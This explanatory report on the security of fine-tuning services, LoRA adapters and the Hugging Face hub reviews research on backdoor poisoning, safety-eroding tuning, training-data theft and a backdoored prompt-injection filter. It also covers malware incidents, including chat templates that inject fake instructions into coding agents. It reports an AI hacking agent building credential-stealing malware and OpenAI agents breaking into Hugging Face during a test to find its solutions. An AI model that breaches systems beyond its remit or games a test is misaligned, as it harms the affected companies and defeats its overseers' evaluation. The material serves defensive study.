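Nobody seems to have measured how large this difference in behaviour is. Ajibode and colleagues, for example, did not compare adapters with full models. A good test would offer developers an adapter and a full model from equally unknown publishers and record what they checked before running each one.

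### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Much of this trust depends on the rules of one website, Hugging Face, which may soon have a new owner. On 3 September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy the site for about $12.9 billion. The site then held more than three million models, and over 200,000 companies used it, according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

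The purchase has not yet closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. Two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* said the US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Those questions concern competition and don't imply that the hub is unsafe.

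Selling the Hugging Face hub to Nvidia would not resolve the insurer's doubts about PlainClaims. The same strangers would upload adapters, and Nvidia would know no more than Hugging Face does about how the uploaders trained them. Users already depend on a single company for the hub, so the sale would not create that dependence.

The owner does decide how the hub works. It could permanently retire the names of deleted accounts, require publishers to state the exact version of the base model, or verify more of the people behind accounts. Each change would protect users who never read a security report. A bad decision would affect just as many people, including those who find the hub's models through Vertex AI, Azure or Kaggle. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would help improve the hub's safety and model evaluation.

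Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, because it has published more than 500 models on the hub and sells the chips that many other models run on. Huang has promised that the hub will support models from every developer and will not require Nvidia hardware. Even if he keeps that promise, Nvidia would control the search rankings that help developers choose between its models and everyone else's.

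## What can go wrong inside a fine-tuning service?

A company that doesn't want to run a stranger's adapter can pay a fine-tuning service to train one on its own examples. Suppose the insurer does this and hires a contractor to write 5,000 examples, each pairing the details of a claim with a finished letter. The insurer then picks an open-weight base model from the service's list, uploads the file and receives an endpoint. The result depends on the insurer, the contractor, the publisher of the base model, the service and any other customers who share the service's machines.

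### Harm from ordinary training data

The insurer can damage the model even without an attacker. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training on harmless material can weaken those refusals. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues measured this in *Watch your steps* (2025), using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with three billion weights. The model gave harmful answers to 4.4% of a set of dangerous requests before tuning, and to 42.7% after they tuned it on ordinary programming exercises. Li, Liu and colleagues also found that harmless examples can undermine a chat model's safety training, in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

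To find this out, the insurer would have to send the same dangerous requests to the model before and after tuning and compare the answers, because reading letters wouldn't reveal it. The service could run that test too, since it has both versions.

### Poisoned training examples

The contractor could plant a backdoor by slipping some poisoned examples in among the 5,000. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data, so larger datasets are not much harder to poison (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

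In their largest experiment, they pre-trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

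The insurer's situation is closer to the team's separate fine-tuning experiments. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions mixed with dangerous questions. Half of the dangerous questions came with a refusal, and the other half ended in a three-word Latin trigger and came with a harmful answer. The tuned model learned to refuse dangerous questions unless they contained the trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

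The researchers then repeated the work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In one version, the trigger made the model answer in German. The attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The version with harmful answers also worked, but it took more poisoned examples than on Llama. Souly and colleagues couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models.

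If the same range held for the insurer, the contractor would need to poison 1 to 1.8% of the letters. At 1%, an employee who read 100 letters at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing all 50 poisoned ones. A computer search for odd recurring phrases would do better against a fixed trigger phrase, but it wouldn't find a trigger that is a topic, such as flood damage.

A poisoned model could even score higher on quality tests than one tuned on clean data. Souly and colleagues gave 100 easy science questions to three versions of Llama. The original got 95% right, a version tuned on clean data got 50%, and a version tuned with 100 poisoned examples got 75%. They suspect the poisoned version kept more of its ability because its training data was more varied. Both tuned versions lost some of their points by answering in the wrong format.

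The service's learning rate and the order of the training data also affect whether poisoning succeeds. On GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% from 90 to 20. Poisoned examples at the start of a run mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate on Llama was close to zero.

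A customer that knows what the backdoor does can remove much of it more easily. About 100 examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English cut the success rate of the German backdoor to below 30%, but the insurer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

The tested behaviours were also simple. The model was meant to produce gibberish, switch language or drop a refusal whenever the trigger appeared. A contractor might prefer a model that understates the damage when a particular garage did the repair but assesses other claims properly. Souly and colleagues didn't test anything so selective, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. They also note that nobody has studied closely how easily an attacker could get into a company's fine-tuning data through its contractors.

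Newer tests give another reason not to treat 50 to 90 as a fixed threshold. Li, Liu and colleagues reran several published attacks under the same conditions and found that success varied greatly between models. One of the attacks plants a backdoor in one language that then works in others. Earlier work reported near-perfect results for it on larger models, but it failed completely in the new tests, which used models with one to four billion weights.

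### Base models that turn harmful after tuning

Clean letters wouldn't protect the insurer from a tampered base model. Gloaguen and colleagues showed that an attacker can publish a model that passes safety tests but becomes harmful once a customer fine-tunes it. Before publishing it, the attacker repeatedly simulates a customer's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the harmful behaviour appears only after that tuning. The attacker doesn't need to see the customer's data.

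The table compares an ordinary copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an altered one. It gives the percentage of dangerous requests that each model answered before and after tuning on four harmless datasets.

| Model | Before tuning | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Altered | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |

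A customer who tested both models before tuning would have found the altered one slightly safer.

The method also worked for advertising. An altered copy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, named a restaurant chain in 0.3% of its answers before tuning and in 65.3% after tuning on mathematics. After tuning on general instructions, the figure was only 0.6%, probably because those examples taught the model to answer ordinary questions without advertising.

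The attack is much weaker when the customer fine-tunes with LoRA, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as robust to the customer's choices. They altered a one-billion-weight model to advertise, and the advertisement appeared in 43.6% of answers after full fine-tuning on medical questions, compared with 8.8% after LoRA. On programming data, the rate fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. Learning rates above or below the one in the main experiments also brought the rate under 5%. An insurer whose service tunes with LoRA is therefore less exposed to this attack than the table suggests, although these figures cover advertising and not the loss of refusals. The largest model in the study had three billion weights.

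The obvious defence is to test the model after tuning instead of relying on published safety results for the base model. The bad behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a test that catches ordinary loss of refusals should catch this too. But the test could miss another version that Gloaguen and colleagues built, in which tuning activates a backdoor that produces the advertisement only when the prompt contains a keyword.

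Attackers could use similar methods on other kinds of model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes planting a backdoor in a model that processes images, suppressing it before publication and letting the customer's fine-tuning bring it back. Cleaning the training data wouldn't remove a backdoor already in the base model. Li, Liu and colleagues found more generally that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stops attacks at another.

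### Theft of the customer's training data

The publisher of the base model could also try to steal the insurer's data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, planted a backdoor that makes a tuned model repeat the questions from its fine-tuning data. For the insurer, those questions are the claim details, which may include names and injuries. The publisher only needs to send prompts to the tuned model and read the answers.

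The researchers tried this on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, each tuned on 5,000 examples. At best, they recovered 76.3% of the questions word for word under realistic conditions, and 94.9% when they already knew the questions' opening words. The altered base models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, or slightly better.

The attack depends on whether the tuning software is set to train the model to predict both the question and the answer, or only the answer. Several common tools train on both by default, including the version of TRL (Hugging Face's library for training language models) that the researchers examined. Training on both makes the model memorise the questions, and the backdoor then lets the attacker retrieve them. Training only on the answers should remove much of what the attack relies on, so the insurer has good reason to ask which setting the service uses.

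The other defences had serious drawbacks:

- **Asking for the data:** The researchers asked a tampered model in plain language to repeat its training questions, using different wording from the attacker's. It gave up 26.7% of them, compared with 4.6% for a clean model, which would have alerted a careful customer. When the attacker used a nonsense phrase as the trigger, the same test recovered only 6.2%.
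- **Training for longer:** This could make the theft more successful, because the model learned the questions better.
- **Differential privacy:** This technique adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence. It reduced the leak but often made the model much worse at its job.

Traffic records might help more. The researchers started from a list of 50 to 300 common words and collected 2,000 answers for each opening word they used. That could mean 100,000 requests or more, which a service could notice if they all came from one account. An internal tool that only employees can reach is safer still, provided the publisher cannot send it prompts.

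In the earlier *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered a model's weights so that an attacker could reconstruct individual training examples with certainty. Zhang, Sun and colleagues point out that this method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which an ordinary endpoint doesn't provide. Feng and Tramèr also showed that a loose setting of differential privacy gives little protection if the base model is untrustworthy.

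A different 2024 paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*, recommends that publishers release fingerprints of their models. The insurer could then detect a stranger's altered copy of a well-known model. But a dishonest publisher's fingerprint would match its own backdoored model. When a company such as OpenAI tunes its own closed models, it is both the publisher and the service, so it already has the customer's data and doesn't need a backdoor to get it.

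### Which weights answer the customer?

The service has more control over the model than any other party. It could add its own examples to the training data, edit the weights afterwards or skip the training. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a malicious third party hired to tune a model plants a backdoor in it.

An insurer with access only to an endpoint sees only the model's text. If its letters improve, the service may have tuned the model, or it may have given the untuned base model a hidden instruction to write in the insurer's style. The service could also switch to a more heavily compressed model months later to save money. Asking the same question twice proves little, because services usually choose words with some randomness, so the answers can differ even when the weights are the same.

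*vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a harmless backdoor to test whether a service trained on the customer's data. The customer adds a few examples to its dataset, fewer than 1% of the total. Each has an unusual phrase at the end of the question and an unlikely sentence, called the signature, at the start of the answer. After training, the customer sends the model about ten questions that contain the phrase. If the signature keeps appearing in the answers, the service must have trained on at least some of the customer's file.

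The researchers tested vTune on models including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Google's open-weight Gemma family. They found no harm to the models' normal performance, and the signature never appeared in 100 answers to questions without the phrase. They put the probability of a cheating service passing the test by luck at around 10⁻⁴⁰.

That probability comes from a binomial formula. If each answer has a chance q of matching the signature, the probability of at least k matches in N answers is

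P = Σ C(N, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to N

If q is one in 10,000 and the customer requires five matches in ten, P is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. But the formula assumes the ten answers are independent, and every test question has the same signature. A cheat who gave the same guessed signature every time would match all ten times or not at all, so the chance of passing would be one in 10,000. A long signature is still very hard to guess, but 10⁻⁴⁰ overstates the evidence against this kind of cheating.

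A pass also doesn't show that the service used all 5,000 letters or that it added nothing else. A failure doesn't prove that the service skipped the training, because the model may not have learned the signature. But the test is easy enough to repeat every week, and if the signature suddenly disappeared, that would suggest that the endpoint had started using different weights.

### Proofs of training

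Some researchers want the service to prove that it did the training correctly. In one approach, proof-of-learning, the service saves copies of the weights during training and records the data it used at each point. The customer then repeats some of the steps and compares the results. This takes a lot of computation, and identical steps can give slightly different weights on different hardware, so the customer has to accept small mismatches. According to Zhang, Pal and colleagues, later work showed that a dishonest service can exploit this tolerance. *PoTS* (2025) instead proposes checking individual steps during training, because checks made only afterwards are poor at detecting small weight changes such as backdoors.

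Zero-knowledge proofs offer a stronger guarantee. They let a service prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the weights or the data. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation they require. One system that Zhang, Pal and colleagues reviewed in 2024 took 15 minutes to prove a single training step on a model with about ten million weights.

Newer systems reduce the work by proving only the LoRA training. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies its method to Llama models with up to 13 billion weights and describes the extra computation as reasonable. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents proofs that tie the tuned model to a declared starting model, training program and dataset, and describes the method as practical for real adapter training today.

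Such a proof would stop the service from skipping steps or secretly adding data, but it wouldn't show that the data was clean. If the contractor had poisoned 50 of the letters, the service could still prove that it had trained on all 5,000. A proof of training also doesn't show which weights the service uses to answer a request next month. That would take a separate proof for each answer.

### Other customers on the same machines

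Services save money by running many customers' jobs on the same equipment, which creates a risk of leaks between customers. In November 2024, Unit 42 described two flaws in Google's Vertex AI. Someone with permission to run custom training jobs could gain access to all the data services in a project, which is a customer's group of resources. If an employee deployed a malicious model, it could copy the other tuned models in the same project, including their adapters. Google fixed both flaws after Unit 42 reported them.

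Those flaws exposed models and data within one customer's project. They could have let the insurer's contractor steal its claims model, but they were not shown to let one company steal from another. The bucket-name attack on Vertex AI does make that possible, because the attacker can be an outsider.

A bug in a serving engine that handles several customers' adapters in one batch could also match a request to the wrong adapter. The insurer's prompt would then go through weights trained on another customer's private data. The insurer might mistake one strange letter for an ordinary error. A vTune signature would help detect a lasting mix-up, but probably not one that affected a single request in a million.

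### Is a reputable service safer than a public download?

A fine-tuning service is safer than a downloaded adapter in several ways. The insurer knows who runs the service and has a contract with it. Nobody can take over the service's identity by registering an abandoned username. If the insurer uses the model through an endpoint, it never loads a weights file, so a malicious pickle file can't run on its machines. A large provider also has little reason to risk its reputation to save the cost of one training run. Zhang, Pal and colleagues consider cheating a bigger problem on decentralised networks, where a customer may know little about whoever does the training.

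A reputable service can still handle untrustworthy data and models. Souly and colleagues planted their backdoors by uploading examples to OpenAI's own service, which trained on them. A service may also offer base models from outside publishers, as Vertex AI did with the model whose name Unit 42 took over.

The contractor's letters are probably a bigger worry for the insurer than a dishonest service. Someone could poison them with a few dozen examples and without knowing how to alter weights. The insurer can reduce that risk by splitting the writing between several contractors and searching the combined file for unusual patterns. It can also choose a base model that comes directly from a developer it trusts and a service that returns the adapter, so that it can examine the adapter if the letters start to look wrong.

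## What malicious files have been found on model hubs?

Attackers have repeatedly uploaded malware disguised as AI models to Hugging Face. In most cases that security researchers have published, the files attacked the computer that loaded them, for example to steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency. A few instead changed a model's behaviour through its chat template. None of these cases involved a backdoor in an adapter's weights.

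Most of the malicious repositories were presented as full models. But adapter repositories can contain the same kinds of file, so attackers could use the same four routes there.

| Route | What sets it off | Does a safetensors weights file prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | Loading the weights | Yes |
| Other code in the repository | Loading the model with permission for that code to run | No |
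| Installer script | Running the script | No |
| Altered chat template | Sending the model a message | No |

Criminals have also used the hub as ordinary file storage. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a case, unrelated to AI models, in which a fake antivirus app fetched its malware from a Hugging Face repository.

### Code hidden in pickle files

Malware inside a pickle file runs as soon as someone loads the weights. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that contained such malware. The malware in each checked the operating system and then opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can control the machine remotely.

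Hugging Face scans uploads with Picklescan, which flagged neither model. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual format and deliberately broken the pickle data partway through. Python follows a pickle's instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the break. Picklescan reported an error at the break and missed the dangerous functions.

The security company ReversingLabs found the two models, which seem to have been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than a real campaign. Help Net Security gives no download figures.

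Another weakness of Picklescan is that it relies on a list of dangerous functions. According to ReversingLabs, researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, found functions that could run code but weren't on the list.

A simpler case came in March 2026, when a repository offered a 10.2 KB pickle file as a Qwen2 language model. It had 108 downloads in three days, according to an individual researcher's report, halaali198's *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). The hub's scanners had either passed the file or not yet checked it. Hugging Face has since removed it. No working language model fits in 10 KB, so the file size alone should have made a careful user suspicious.

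Security researchers probably uploaded some of these files. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security company JFrog once flagged about 100 suspicious models, roughly 20% of which opened a reverse shell. JFrog said that other security researchers may have uploaded them, so a count of malicious models can overstate the number of criminals.

### Repository code that runs on loading

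Some models need Python code that the standard loading library doesn't include, so their repositories supply it. Hugging Face's libraries should run this code only if the developer turns on an option called trust_remote_code. The code can then do anything the developer's own programs can do.

A campaign that began in September 2026 relied on users activating the malicious code. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, according to a report on a Russian security news site (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2 and aimed them at people who run models on GPU servers.

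The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The script disguised the program as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. The repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. The hub's scanners missed it because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and didn't detect what the Python code would do.

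Pluto found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, deleted the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face later blocked the most popular fake, though a copy under another account was still available when Pluto published its findings.

Pluto also found evidence that the malware had run on real machines. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. The researchers saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. They warned that the download count doesn't equal the number of infected servers.

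JFrog reported another case on 24 November 2026, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes. A new account had uploaded a fake Llama 3.2 model containing a program that stole credentials. The program could start in three ways:

- through repository code, if the developer had turned on trust_remote_code
- through two malicious pickle files
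- through a chat template that tried to escape from the templating software and run code.

Once running, the program collected keys and passwords from the server's settings and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that lets its servers contact the hub might not notice this traffic. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing those servers to download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads.

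JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI hacking agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded the fake model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and leaked its access key and database password. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second fake model that had no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

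Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign that the malware had stolen anyone else's credentials, and ThreatRoundup gives no download count. PyTorch, the library that opens these pickle files, would have blocked them under the default settings in version 2.6 and later. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, would have blocked the template attack, but some serving software renders templates without that protection.

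### Flaws in the check on remote code

Even developers who left trust_remote_code off could have run a stranger's code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a repository, but chose which code to run in a separate step, when it loaded the model. An attacker only had to make the loader find code that the download check had missed.

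The flaws gave attackers several ways to do this:

- The loader treated a file with one particular name as custom code, but the check didn't. An attacker could add this file to a working model, which would still produce normal images.
- Diffusers fetched and checked the configuration file before it fetched everything else. An attacker could point the configuration to malicious code in the gap between the two requests, which lasted about 0.3 seconds. This would be hard to do to a chosen victim, but repeatedly changing a popular repository and changing it back would eventually catch someone.
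- The check could miss code from a different repository than the model's. It didn't run at all when someone loaded a model from a local folder.

In Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, Hugging Face fixed the flaws by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month, so the flaws could have affected many companies, but Zaban and Shani don't report any attacks that used them.

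The library's maintainers recommended that teams unable to update immediately check local model folders for unexpected Python files, according to The Hacker News (2026). Requesting an exact version of a repository also prevents the timing attack, because both requests then fetch the same version.

On 4 June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a similar flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let an attacker run code through a model's configuration file during an ordinary load, as SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026).

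This flaw could also have put adapter users at risk, because loading an adapter can automatically download the base model it refers to. An attacker could have published a harmless-looking adapter that referred to a malicious base model.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

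The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could replace that command without changing the repository, so a scan of the files couldn't reveal everything the script might do. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed without showing an error.

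The trust_remote_code setting offered no protection, because users started the script themselves. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run it on Windows to wipe the machine and change every password stored there.

The repository reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers to make the repository look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and fitted one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The number of people who ran the script is unknown.

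HiddenLayer also found more malware through the suspicious accounts. Some of these accounts followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same malicious script on 24 April. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

### Poisoned chat templates

An altered chat template can add instructions to the model's input that don't appear in the chat window, without running malicious code on the machine. Pillar Security, an AI security company, described this attack in July 2025. According to its *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, an attacker can also make the hub's web page show a clean template while the downloaded file contains the altered one.

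Early evidence suggested that attackers weren't using malicious templates. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson checked templates from the 156,838 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. Many were identical, so he narrowed them to about 50 for closer inspection. He found nothing malicious and called the attack "plausible but currently unexploited".

A second audit, *Canary*, covered 185,000 GGUF models and flagged 24 templates as malicious. Twenty could run code in vulnerable software. The other four changed the model's behaviour without running code, and one of them made the model insert a link and conceal the reason for choosing it. That repository had "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment. The auditors are anonymous and claim no false positives, but nobody seems to have checked this independently. Newer uploads or different criteria may explain why the audit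 found more than Hodgkinson did.

### Malspark's scan of 3.27 million repositories

Stronger evidence came from Malspark, a security research project. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 found five malicious GGUF models from two uploaders. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day.

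The scan looked for harmful instructions in chat templates and for extra data at the end of GGUF files. A GGUF file records where its weights end, and the programs that run the model ignore anything after that point. An attacker can therefore attach a complete program without affecting the model. This doesn't work with safetensors, because the loader rejects files with extra data at the end.

An uploader called Mir2k hid a Windows remote-access program in two models advertised as uncensored, then on 26 November changed the models' templates so that every answer began with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. A copy downloaded before the change would have contained the program but not the new template, so it would have answered normally when tested.

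The other uploader, timdedid, targeted coding agents, which are AI systems that can run commands on a user's computer. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. This triggered backdoor was in the template rather than the model's weights.

The word "victims" in Düzgün's title overstates what the scan found. He notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. A download also does no harm until a person or an agent runs the command.

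All five models were still online when Malspark published its findings on 27 November. Hugging Face had removed them by 29 November, when the download count was 2,807, according to the Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃, 2026).

The scan found five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories, but most of those repositories probably had no GGUF file to check, so the ratio likely understates the risk. Hodgkinson's January count of GGUF models was less than 5% of that total. The scan also missed anything Hugging Face had already removed, such as the credential stealer JFrog had reported two days earlier.

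The scan couldn't detect harmful behaviour learned during training, because it didn't examine what the weights do. Malspark also offers a tool that removes hidden data and rebuilds a clean GGUF file, but the tool leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

### Did the July 2026 break-in alter stored models?

An attacker who broke into a model hub could tamper with popular models without having to persuade anyone to try a new one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, apparently to find the test's solutions. They got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's data-processing servers.

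The only customer content accessed in the attack on Hugging Face was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test, according to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company also checked its published software packages and found them clean.

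However, the agents got further into Hugging Face's systems than those five datasets suggest. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that they reached service credentials and a small set of source-code repositories, and obtained write permissions. Hugging Face's own investigation, which outside forensic specialists supported, found no unauthorised change to its code and no altered package. A customer who kept copies of models from before July could check them independently by comparing them with the versions on the hub.

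### Evidence about adapter weights

All of these cases involved malware, altered templates or a break-in. None is a confirmed example of a published adapter with a backdoor in its weights. Such attacks might be rare because most of the attackers in these cases wanted passwords, money or control of a machine, which malware can give them directly. Changing a template is also easier than training a backdoor, since it requires only a text edit.

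But few people have looked for backdoors in adapter weights. Hodgkinson deliberately left weights out of his study, *Canary* doesn't cover them, and Düzgün searched for other things. Malware also leaves clues, such as an unfamiliar program or a connection to a strange server, while a poisoned adapter might leave none except occasional bad output, such as a faulty insurance letter.

If 100 poisoned adapters were online and each had an independent 1% chance of being found and reported, the chance of no reports would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If better checks raised each adapter's chance to 10%, the chance of no reports would fall to about 0.003%.

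## What harmful behaviour can an adapter's weights carry?

The malicious files on public hubs caused harm through code or templates, but researchers have built adapters that cause it through their weights alone. In laboratory tests, such adapters have let attacks past a security filter, advertised products, run an attacker's script and emailed confidential data to a stranger. The models still did their normal jobs about as well as before. An adapter can also make a model less safe without any attacker, because ordinary training sometimes has unintended side effects.

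### How training ties a condition to a behaviour

A simple example is a security filter, a model that labels each message sent to an AI system as either harmless or a prompt injection, which is text meant to take over the system by giving it new instructions. In the single-author preprint *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained rank-16 adapters to do this on the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5. The clean training data was a public set of 546 labelled messages.

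To plant a backdoor, Lelle copied some of the prompt injections, put the same short phrase in front of each copy and labelled the copies harmless. The adapter trained on both the copies and the correctly labelled originals, which differed only in the phrase and the label.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over all the examples. With N clean examples and k poisoned ones, that average is

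L = (E_clean + E_poisoned) / (N + k)

where E_clean and E_poisoned are the total errors on each group. A model that labels every message harmless makes E_clean large. One that ignores the phrase makes E_poisoned large. The model can bring both down only by treating the phrase as an exception, so training pushes it towards exactly the selective behaviour the attacker wants.

The clean examples keep the backdoor hidden. They make up most of the data, and training on them penalises the model whenever the bad behaviour appears without the trigger. An ordinary accuracy test contains no triggers either, so it measures only the behaviour that the clean examples preserved.

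### How many poisoned examples does it take?

Lelle tested the adapters on 116 new messages, 60 of them prompt injections. The attack success rate is the share of those 60 that the filter failed to flag when the trigger came first. The table shows one training run for each number of poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples added | Attack success | Accuracy on clean messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
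| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 50 | 100% | 94.8% |

Ten poisoned examples had no visible effect, since a rate of 1.7% is only one message in 60. Twenty-five poisoned examples, or 4.4% of the enlarged training set, produced a backdoor that worked every time. The highest and lowest accuracies in the table differ by two messages out of 116, which is too small a difference to suggest tampering.

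The jump looks less sudden with more measurements. Lelle trained three adapters at each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24, and average success rose unevenly from 31% to 94%. With 22 poisoned examples, the average was 69%, lower than with 21, and the three runs differed widely. Each run copied a different random selection of messages, and some selections were evidently better than others for training the trigger.

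The 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 needed fewer examples. With five, its three adapters reached 58%, 15% and 3%, an average of 26%. With 15, the larger model averaged 96%, about three times the smaller model's rate. Dong and colleagues had found that the larger versions of LLaMA, an early family of open-weight models from Meta, were easier to backdoor than the smallest. They also found that ChatGLM2, a 6-billion-weight Chinese model, was more vulnerable than any of the LLaMA models, so size can't be the whole explanation.

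Lelle's counts are lower than the 50 to 90 examples that Souly and colleagues needed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages. One likely reason is that the filter only chooses between two words, and that choice is much easier to change than a whole answer.

The exact number of examples matters most to someone who has to slip them into another person's dataset, such as the insurer's contractor. The publisher of a malicious adapter could add a thousand if 25 weren't enough. For a company that downloads the adapter, the unchanged accuracy on clean inputs is more worrying than the number of examples.

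### What the model learns as the trigger

Lelle's phrase, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", cites an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Lelle expected the adapter to learn the general pattern of a technical authority followed by a section number. To test this, Lelle put 42 different openings in front of the prompt injections.

The table shows results for adapters trained with 25 poisoned examples. The Llama column covers two adapters for Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights. A third Llama adapter learned the trigger poorly and reached only about 30%.

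| Opening | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 90–97% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 21–26% |
| Citations of other authorities with a section number | 20% | 43–48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 19–22% |

On Qwen, the backdoor was tied to the token "RFC". Any RFC number triggered it, and it still triggered 81% of the time when the section number was left out. Citing an ISO standard in the same form mostly failed. The backdoor came to respond to other RFC citations as it grew stronger. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact phrase worked about twice as often as other RFC citations, while with 25 the two worked nearly equally often.

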